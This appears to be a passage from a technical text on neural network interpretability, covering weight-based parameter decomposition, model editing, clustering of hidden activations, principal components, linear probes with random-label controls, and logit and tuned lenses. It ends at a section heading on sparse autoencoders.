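The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They started with 38,912 parts, and 9,972 were still in use after training. The model needs about 205 of these, or 2%, at an average token position.

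To see how much of the model's ability the parts capture, they measured its loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability:

| Parts kept, without the leftover | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary parts, with the others removed to random degrees | 2.84 | 26.9% |
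| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and 3.02 to choosing among about 20. The last column shows how far into its original training the model first reached the same loss. The sparsest version predicts only as well as the model did after 8.0% of its training. That drop from 100% looks much worse than the change in loss because language models improve quickly at first and slowly afterwards. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, from replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, but the two models are too different for a firm comparison.

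The adversarial results are weaker. These tests search for combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal damages the output. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. So removing some combinations destroys the output, and a longer search finds them.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 inactive mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a total. Their sum is usually within about 0.3 of zero, but removing only the negative ones leaves about 5. Few people would say that the network was using all 1,000. However, the search had to make the same removals for a whole batch of texts, which was meant to stop it from exploiting noise in any one text. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. Bushnaq and colleagues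 think much better robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough.

Even this limited robustness changes how many parts are needed. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that still makes this prediction. With everything else switched off, 14 parts were enough. When a search could switch the other parts partly back on, those 14 failed completely, and the set grew to 158.

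They then removed the parts that write the output of the second attention layer at the last position. In the original model, this reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. The set of 158 gave almost the same result, 0.021, when tested with the adversarial search. When they instead switched off everything outside the set, the probability stayed near 1, so an analyst using this simpler test would have concluded that the layer did not matter.

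Many of the parts have recognizable roles. One is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another on the word "it". Two parts in later layers seem to make the model predict the angle bracket over other closing marks. Without them, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted marks such as ")" instead. Bushnaq and colleagues could not make sense of every part, and they studied only a small number of the model's behaviours.

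Parts can also cross boundaries in the architecture, such as those between heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but in the second layer, a single pair of parts spread across several heads accounts for most of those heads' attention to preceding tokens. Removing one part of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other parts of the same matrix had little effect.

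### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder also breaks a layer's computation into many simple pieces, but it is a new model that imitates the layer rather than a decomposition of the layer's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with transcoders, and separately with decomposed weights, and compared how much the loss rose. For the same number of active pieces, the decomposed weights raised the loss less. This was true for three ways of counting the pieces, including one based on the total number of active parameters.

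But each method used its standard training. The decomposition was trained to preserve the model's final output, which the comparison also measured, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and evaluated the methods on matched objectives, the decomposition was no longer clearly better. It did perform better when the evaluation differed from the training objective, whereas transcoders trained on the final output tended to do well only on that objective.

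The two methods were also about equally easy to interpret. In a test called intruder detection, a language model reads several texts on which a part or transcoder feature is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. The parts scored about as well as layer-by-layer transcoders when importances below 0.1 counted as zero, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

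The methods differed most clearly when they had more pieces to use. Transcoders used nearly all of them, often by splitting one general piece into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with the usual number of parts and with half, twice and four times that number. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts stayed active, though these were counted differently from the 9,972. The rule about combinations explains why the number barely changed. It would require narrow copies of one mechanism to be removable in any combination, but switching several back on at once would make the output too large.

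### Editing a model by hand

Because the parts are pieces of the model's actual weights, changing one changes the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Changing what follows every colon would not work, because most colons do not begin emoticons. They found several parts that are active on the first character of an emoticon but little or not at all elsewhere, and edited one of them.

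The edit leaves the read direction v alone and replaces the write direction u with one that raises the probability of the token "o". If e is that token's direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

W′ = W − u vᵀ − α e vᵀ

The last term is negative because v·x is negative where this part is active, so the two signs cancel. The model then predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon, with limited changes elsewhere.

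Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with a standard technique called LoRA, which they used to train small additions to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the model's behavior less than the hand edit did on the surrounding text, but more on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed it less on both. They say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that someone can use a part's role to plan an edit, but not that this is the best way to edit a model.

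### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

To decompose this small model, Bushnaq and colleagues used a second network to predict the importances. Based on the layer sizes they give, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself. Training ran for 400,000 steps, and each step included several extra runs of the model to find damaging combinations. The largest current language models are thousands of times larger than the one decomposed here.

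One way to save work is to explain only some of the model's behaviour. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the earlier, random version of the method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence, with little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected the link from Woods to golf but not the link from golf to Woods.

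Two sentences barely constrain what the parts do on other text, because the sentences produce activations in only a few directions and training leaves the parts arbitrary in all the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) confirmed this problem on two Python phrases in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Parts found from the phrases alone reproduced the model's answers, but removing them had heavy side effects on ordinary text.

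Targeted decomposition trains on the chosen text and on general text at the same time. Each matrix gets a catch-all part containing everything that the small parts do not cover. The catch-all always stays on for general text, but an adversarial search can remove it on the chosen text, so the small parts have to work without it there. Training also penalizes the use of small parts on general text, which pushes any mechanism that the chosen text does not need into the catch-all.

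Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. The decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and found 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. A model made only of these parts had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the". Many of the parts also matter elsewhere, so removing them all would affect more than CSS. But some are very specific, including one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

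They then tested a 12-layer model on the phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to the numpy phrase and one to the pandas phrase, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than removal, because training rewards parts for being removable but not swappable. They tried only these two pairs, and the swap worked for both.

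The targeted parts were also fairly reproducible. Two runs on the Python phrases from different random starting points produced very similar read directions. For full decompositions of the same model, Vigouroux and Sharkey cite an average similarity of only about 0.5 (1 would mean identical) between best-matching directions. But they warn that short memorized phrases are easy targets. If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may also find only one and leave the other in the catch-all.

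A different approach uses less compute to decompose each matrix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each part to one activation feature of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. The same signal represents the feature and switches the part on. Training compares the parts' output with the matrix's own output, so the computation doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

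They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran the adversarial method and a transcoder on the same matrices. These are the intruder-detection scores, where guessing gives 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
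| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The adversarial method was close to guessing on the two larger models. Poor tuning could be part of the reason. Bushnaq and colleagues say the strength of the importance penalty often needs adjusting for each model, but Cao and colleagues started with the same value for all three models. They also tried adjusting it automatically during training, which did not help.

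Edits to Qwen-3-8B were also more selective. Cao and colleagues removed the parts with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured what share of the total change in features fell on that feature. The share was about 5%, which was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. Most of the change still fell on the matrix's many thousands of other features.

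The method achieves this partly by giving up two requirements of the adversarial method. Its parts do not have to add up to the original weights, and the inactive ones do not have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues show that without these requirements, a transcoder for a single matrix is a kind of parameter decomposition in which the same direction determines both when a part is active and what it reads. When they penalized the transcoder for damage from random removals, its score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still consider removability valuable for making independent edits, but have not found a way to add it to their method.

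## What does grouping similar hidden activations show?

Recording the hidden activations for many inputs and seeing which inputs produce similar ones takes less work than analyzing the weights. The classic tool for this is hierarchical cluster analysis, which arranges the inputs in a tree.

### Building the tree

The tiny feedforward network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the procedure.

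1. Run the network on every input and record one hidden vector for each. The vectors are (0.27, 0.27) for input (0, 0), (0.12, 0.88) for (0, 1), (0.73, 0.12) for (1, 0) and (0.50, 0.73) for (1, 1).
2. Measure the distance between every pair of vectors. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For (0, 1) and (1, 1) it is √(0.38² + 0.15²) = 0.41.
3. Merge the closest pair into a group. Here 0.41 is the smallest of the six distances, so (0, 1) and (1, 1) merge.
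4. Repeat until one group remains. Next, (0, 0) and (1, 0) merge at 0.48. The two pairs then join at 0.69, the average of the four distances between them.
5. Draw each merger as a fork whose height is the distance at which it happened. The result is a tree, or dendrogram.

Averaging is one rule for the distance between groups. Another common rule, Ward's criterion, merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. To get a list of clusters, an analyst cuts the tree at some height, which determines the number of clusters.

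### Phrases and sounds

Wermter built such a tree from the hidden vectors of his phrase-labelling network. Noun groups, verb groups and prepositional groups formed separate branches. In the part of the tree he printed, "the" appears in two places, near "fourteenth" and "morning" among the noun groups and near "at" and "nine" among the prepositional groups. The positions differ because the network has a memory of earlier words.

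Some separation was inevitable because the output units compute the label from the three hidden activations alone, so a network that makes no errors must give differently labelled words different vectors. The tree also shows that the classes are separated by distance, which correct labels do not guarantee. It does not show which earlier word caused the difference, because pooling all the vectors discards the order of the sentences. Wermter rated the method's support for recurrent networks as low.

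Bullinaria's reading network produced 12,744 hidden vectors, too many for one readable tree, so he first clustered the average vector for each of the 65 main pairings of a letter with a sound. Vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly formed separate branches, although "k" with its normal sound was grouped with the silent letters. Different sounds of "a" stayed together because they shared a letter, while "i" and "y" were grouped by sound.

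He then checked individual words, using 72 instances of the vowel "i". The tree had one main cluster for the long vowel, as in "gibe", and one for the short vowel, as in "tint". But "give" fell in the long cluster next to "gibe", and "pint" fell in the short cluster next to "tint". Long-vowel words ending in "-ind" were also in the wrong cluster. The network pronounces all of these words correctly, but someone who had only the tree would conclude that it had learned the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel and had missed the exceptions.

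Another tree, of words with "a" and "o", suggests that averaging made the first tree look more orderly than the data were. The "o" words clustered poorly, and the averages for their sounds were closer to each other than to the words they represented.

### Why correct answers end up in the wrong cluster

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and outputs yes when that unit's activation is above 0.5. Three inputs give activations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. The first two are 0.10 apart and the last two are 0.40 apart, so clustering groups the first two and leaves the third on its own. But the network outputs no for the first input and yes for the other two, so the second input is grouped with one that has a different output and separated from the one that has the same output.

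Euclidean distance, which the network never computes, counts every hidden unit equally, even those with almost no influence on the output in question. The network's output weights make some hidden units matter more than others. "Give" and "gibe" differ in one letter, so most of their 300 activations are probably similar, but a small difference is enough to change the vowel if it is in units with large weights to the vowel outputs.

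The distances also varied little, so they gave the method little information for grouping. The mean distance between the 65 averages was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For the "i" words, the mean was 3.8 and the standard deviation 0.8. Such small variation is typical of spaces with many dimensions. If we scatter points at random in a square with sides of length 1, the mean distance is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a 300-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the mean is 7.07 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart.

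Bullinaria concluded that clustering doesn't make much sense for such data. That seems slightly too strong, because his distances vary by 15% to 21% of their mean, compared with about 3% for the random points, and vowels did separate from consonants. But the fine branches are much less trustworthy than the large ones. The exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters when he trained the network with only 30 hidden units, so having fewer dimensions did not solve the problem. He thought the method could still be useful where exceptions are noise that a network should ignore.

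### Grouping units by their connections

Clustering can also mean grouping the units of a network by the strength of their connections. This uses weights instead of activations, and its purpose is to find modules, meaning parts that work largely on their own. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a point and each weight, without its sign, as the strength of a link. A good division has strong links within groups and weak links between them. He measured this with the normalized cut:

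n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving the group) / (total link strength of the group's units)

The sum runs over all groups. One possible grouping of the tiny network puts input 1, hidden unit 1 and the output in one group, and input 2 and hidden unit 2 in the other. The links between the two groups have a total strength of 4. The units' link strengths add up to 14 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller one, so the n-cut is 4/14 + 4/10 = 0.69. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.34, so roughly a third of the link strength crosses the boundary.

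Filan trained networks on images of handwritten digits, removing 90% of their weights during training, and compared each network with 320 copies in which he had shuffled the weights within each layer. With the units split into ten groups, about 71% of the link strength in the trained networks ran between groups, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the figure for trained networks to 67%, while the shuffled copies stayed at 74%. Every trained network had a lower share than all of its shuffled copies. The effect is consistent but small, and most of the link strength still runs between groups.

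The structure seems to come from learning something, not from the training procedure. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more modular than their shuffled copies. When Filan made the set small enough to memorize, the networks that memorized it were more modular. He also expected networks that had to handle both digits and pictures of lines to divide into separate parts for each, but their n-cuts were between those of networks trained on digits alone and on lines alone.

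Removing one of the groups usually reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of units, though not for every group. The groups did not seem to specialize in particular kinds of image, so an analyst cannot label one as, for example, the part that recognizes sevens.

### Clusters in current language models

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, and 200,000 tokens make about 20 billion pairs. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that it needed 229 GB of memory to cluster a small language model's hidden activations for 200,000 tokens, and it failed on larger sets. K-means, which chooses a fixed number of cluster centres and repeatedly moves each to the average of its nearest vectors, handled 500,000 tokens in about 7 minutes with 17.5 GB. Their own method learns a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, from which a small network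 can approximately reconstruct the original activations. It took 9 minutes and used 2.5 GB.

Researchers who keep the hierarchical method therefore reduce the data first. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) drops words that occur fewer than five times, samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and then uses Ward's criterion to form 400 clusters. The frequency cutoff excludes rare words, where a model's exceptions may well lie.

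Yu and colleagues tested whether the clusters matter to the output. They removed the direction of a cluster's average vector from the hidden vector the model bases its answer on, then measured how much the model's confidence changed. When RoBERTa sorted news articles by topic, the change was about 0.72 with all three methods. For Llama-2-7B on the same task, it was only between 0.01 and 0.03.

Three language models, acting as judges, also ranked how well the words in each cluster fitted the model's answer. On Llama, the codebook produced the largest change in confidence on all three tasks, but the judges ranked another method first every time. On the news task they preferred K-means, whose directions had the smallest effect, although they agreed poorly with each other there. A cluster can evidently make sense to a reader without the output depending on it.

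Many checks test only whether a cluster makes sense. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compares K-means clusters with the grammatical categories of programming languages, and has people and GPT-4o name the rest. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies hierarchical clustering to a model that controls robots. Another model names each cluster from the video clips nearest its centre, and the score is the similarity between that name and the clips' frames. This score does not measure whether the robot's movements depend on the named category.

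Clusters can also be checked against the results of another method. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups pieces of text by a measure called susceptibility instead of by activations, and reports that 259 of 510 clusters match a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. The other 251 clusters could be real categories that the autoencoder missed, or noise.

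Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, in four steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is" and keep the five most active features at each token in each layer.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations rise and fall together over the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
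3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, because they are too general.
4. Treat each set of linked features as a group.

One group stood for China and another for capital cities. When the researchers switched off the China group and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja". They could also swap the relation, for example from a country's capital to its language. These are the shares of attempts in which the model gave the intended new answer:

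| What they swapped | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Deng and colleagues had chosen some of the groups by looking at what happened when they were removed, which could have inflated these figures. But they used differently worded prompts for the swaps, so the groups also work on sentences other than those used to find them. Swapping the relation to "past tense", "synonym" or "antonym" never worked, so the method found no usable group for these. The features' automatic descriptions were also a poor guide to what a group does. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

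Groups of features can also look meaningful by accident. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for clusters whose features together represent a mixture of several states. The same pattern could appear if each feature covered its own region of the activations, so the main test is whether the mixture predicts more than the best single feature. The paper applies this test to 13 promising clusters and to 3 null clusters for comparison. It also tries to steer the model with the clusters, but calls those results only suggestive.

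### Categories nobody had named

The best reason to use clustering is that the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which property to look for, as they would when training a probe. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) took a million hidden vectors from the image classifier InceptionV1 and used a program to place similar ones near each other on a flat map. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image to represent each average. They had tried K-means and other clustering methods, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

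When researchers compared the map's regions for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed one that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that a baseball could make the classifier mistake a whale for a shark, which they would have been unlikely to test without the map. To check the idea without relying on the map, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". Ten pasted images of this kind, each tried on 1,000 photographs, produced the predicted wrong answer about two times in five.

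Like Bullinaria's averages, the map hides a vector that is unlike its neighbours, because it averages them together. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features. The map also contains only what occurs in the sampled images.

Researchers now use the same approach to study reasoning in language models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features on the activations for whole sentences. With so few features, the autoencoder has to capture broad differences between sentences, which the paper uses to list types of reasoning step without defining them beforehand. The list does not show the order in which the steps occur, just as Wermter's tree does not show that "the" came after "in". To recover the order, an analyst has to record which cluster follows which in the original sequence,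 and the clusters can then become the states of a machine.

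## Which directions in the hidden activations matter to the output?

Clustering counts every hidden unit equally, although some have far larger output weights than others. An analyst can instead choose a direction in the space of hidden activations and measure how far along it each input lies. A direction is a list v with one number for each hidden unit, and an input's position along it is its projection:

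D = v·H = Σᵢ vᵢ Hᵢ

In the network with two hidden units, the direction (1, 0) gives the first unit's activation, and (1, −1) gives the first unit's activation minus the second's. There are infinitely many directions, so the result depends on how the analyst chooses among them.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis chooses the direction along which the projections vary most. It then takes the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix

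Sᵢⱼ = Σ (Hᵢ − mean of Hᵢ)(Hⱼ − mean of Hⱼ)

where the sum runs over all inputs. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. Each eigenvalue, divided by the sum of them all, is the share of the total variance that its component carries.

For the tiny network, the first component is about (0.52, −0.85) and accounts for 83% of the variance. It ranks the four inputs in the same order as the network's output, so here one number per input preserves most of what matters to the output.

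The reading network is much harder to plot. Bullinaria found that its first three components carry only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so any three-dimensional plot leaves out about three-quarters of it. A version with 30 hidden units was only slightly better, at 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%. The first two components did separate the averages for vowels, consonants and silent letters, but "give" and the "-ind" words still appeared among words with the other vowel sound, as they had in the cluster tree.

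Multi-dimensional scaling kept more of the structure. It moves points around a flat map until the order of their distances matches the original as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two components. Exceptions now tended to lie at the edge of the wrong cluster, close to the right one.

Wermter plotted the principal components of his phrase-labelling network's hidden activations and found noun, verb and prepositional groups in different areas. The network had only three hidden units, so a two-dimensional plot discards one dimension. He still thought the plot, like the cluster tree, gave the extracted knowledge only limited structure.

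Principal component analysis, like clustering, does not use the output weights. A hidden unit that varies widely helps determine the first component even if its output weights are all zero.

### Discriminant analysis and the random-label test

If the analyst already knows which distinction to look for, discriminant analysis can search for a direction that separates the groups. It maximizes the share of the variation in the projections that lies between groups:

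separation = B / S

B = Σ (size of group) × (group mean − overall mean)²

S = Σ (projection − overall mean)²

The first sum runs over groups and the second over inputs. For example, if two words with a long vowel have projections of 2 and 4, and two with a short vowel have 8 and 10, the overall mean is 6. B is 36 and S is 40, so the separation is 0.9. A separation of 1 means that all members of each group have the same projection.

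Bullinaria used the method to look for the direction that distinguishes the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "tint". With 160 words, the separation was 1.0000, and it was the same when he assigned those words to two groups at random.

A direction in this network has 300 adjustable numbers. Requiring a projection of 1 for every word in one group and 0 for every word in the other gives 160 equations in those 300 unknowns. Such a system normally has a solution however the words are grouped, so the perfect score contained no information about vowels.

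With all 511 training examples of the two sounds, the true groups scored 0.98 and the random groups 0.61. By a standard result in statistics, random labels should score about 300/510 = 0.59 on average here, so 0.61 is about what chance would produce. Despite this gap between the true and random groups, the direction failed to classify new words and invented words properly, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

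Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and non-words to determine the direction more precisely. The separation fell to 0.83, and more than 6,000 of the points lay in a range where the two groups overlapped. More data could not solve this problem because the method was maximizing the wrong quantity. It favors compact groups, but the network can work without them. An output unit whose weighted sum is 5 has an activation of 0.993, and one whose sum is 10 has 0.99995, so a large spread within a group can make almost no difference to the output.

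He next adjusted the direction step by step until it classified all the points correctly. The separation dropped to 0.73, but the words nearest the boundary were not the ones about which the network's output was least decisive. The same procedure also managed to separate randomly assigned groups, with a score of 0.49. (He must have run that test on a smaller set, since random labels on 14,766 points could hardly score above 0.02.)

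Because the reading network has a single hidden layer, its real direction for this distinction is known. It is the difference between the output weights for the two vowels. Here is how far the other directions lay from it:

| | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | 113° | 24° |
| After step-by-step adjustment | 63° | 3° |

An angle of 90° would mean that the two directions are unrelated. Even if we ignore which end of the line counts as positive, directions 113° apart still differ by 67°. Chance patterns in the larger network's roughly 270 spare hidden units can help separate the groups without influencing the vowel. In the smaller network, Bullinaria could no longer separate random groups, and the directions he found were much closer to the real one.

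### Linear probes and their controls

Discriminant analysis survives in the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off hidden activations. The usual form is logistic regression, which computes

probability of the property = f(v·H + b)

and adjusts v and b to fit labelled examples. An even simpler version takes the average activation vector of the examples with the property and subtracts the average of those without it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) relates probes of this kind to discriminant analysis. The difference of two averages leaves less freedom to fit noise than 300 separately adjusted numbers.

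Bullinaria's random groups also have a modern counterpart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

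selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one. But the second probe can memorize a random tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

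The control can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer because the word itself is easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the random control task is nothing like language. A real tagger has to recognize "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is to memorize each word's tag, so a low score may show only that the probe is bad at memorizing.

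Current work adapts the random labels to test for likely shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers transplant them. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

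*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reasonably takes a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but activations can encode a property without affecting the output. Suppose the tiny network had a third hidden unit that copied the second and had an output weight of zero. A probe for input 2 could rely entirely on the copy and would pass any random-label control, although the copy has no effect on the answer. Bullinaria's direction for 511 words also scored far better on true labels than on random ones, but it still made errors on new words.

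### The network's own output weights

In a network with one hidden layer, there is no need to search for a direction, because the output weights already provide one for each output:

Dⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Hᵢ − θⱼ

The projection is the output before the function f maps it into the range from 0 to 1. Since f never changes the order of its inputs, a word with a higher projection always has a higher output.

Bullinaria had 38 such directions, one for each phoneme, nearly at right angles, with an average angle of 84°. He plotted the words along two directions at a time. In the plot for the long and short "i", every word had a positive projection for its own vowel and a negative one for the other, including the exceptions that earlier plots had misplaced. The separation score along the line between the two vowels was 0.72, lower than the 0.83 that discriminant analysis had reached on the large set with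 a less faithful direction.

As expected, the words close to the boundary included exceptions such as "pint", regular words whose spelling pattern has exceptions, such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations, such as "wind". Oddly spelled words like "sieve" also had weak projections. If an output builds up at a rate proportional to its projection, these words should take longer to read aloud. Bullinaria reports that the predictions broadly agree with experiments on people.

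The plots also showed how the network fails. When he multiplied all the weights and thresholds by a factor below 1, every hidden activation moved towards 0.5, and the words shifted across the plot roughly in parallel. Those nearest the boundary crossed it first, so the network mispronounced uncommon exceptions before regular words, often giving the exceptions a regular pronunciation. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

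Contribution analysis, which Bullinaria credits to Sanger, divides the projection among the hidden units. The contribution of unit i to output j is its activation times its output weight, with a sign that makes support for the network's answer positive:

Cᵢⱼ = sign(Dⱼ) × wᵢⱼ Hᵢ

The tiny network, with output weights of 3 and −2 and a threshold of 1, gives these values:

| Input | Projection | Contribution of hidden unit 1 | Contribution of hidden unit 2 | Answer |
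|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.73 | −0.81 | 0.54 | no |
| (0, 1) | −2.40 | −0.36 | 1.76 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 2.19 | −0.24 | yes |
| (1, 1) | −0.96 | −1.50 | 1.46 | no |

If a hidden unit contributes more than the size of the whole projection, the answer depends on that unit. For (1, 1), hidden unit 2 contributes 1.46 to a projection of size 0.96. Without it, the projection would be 0.50 and the answer would change from no to yes. For (0, 1), the same unit contributes more, 1.76, but the answer would still be no without it.

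In a simple model that Bullinaria had studied with Chater, every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units. With more than about 150 hidden units, no input did. The reading network is robust in the same way, so a list of its most important units would explain little, and an analyst would have to add up many small contributions.

### The logit lens

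Language models also have output weights, which form a large grid called the unembedding matrix, W_U. It converts the final hidden vector into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden vector h after an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(h) )

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is the next-token prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. Researchers typically use this to follow an answer from layer to layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this with character-counting questions to find where the network suppresses the correct answer.

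Bullinaria's guarantee holds only at the last layer. At earlier layers, the vector still has to pass through later ones, which can change it in ways that cannot be determined from the output weights. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The lens can also fail because earlier layers represent things differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by training a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, so that the prediction read from that layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

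That training goal creates a problem similar to the one with discriminant analysis. The tuned lens benefits from any information that correlates with the final answer, whether or not the model uses it. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the tuned lens therefore tends to skip to the answer on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, without showing those steps.

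The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a small change in a hidden vector would alter the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The exact effect depends on the prompt because the layers are not linear, but the lens uses the same matrix for all prompts at a given layer. Estimating these matrices takes computation that the logit lens doesn't need. After that, reading a vector takes a single matrix multiplication.

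In a network with one hidden layer, a small change in hidden unit i changes the projection Dⱼ by exactly wᵢⱼ times that amount. The Jacobian lens is therefore a fairly direct extension of Bullinaria's method to deep networks, though it is approximate.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

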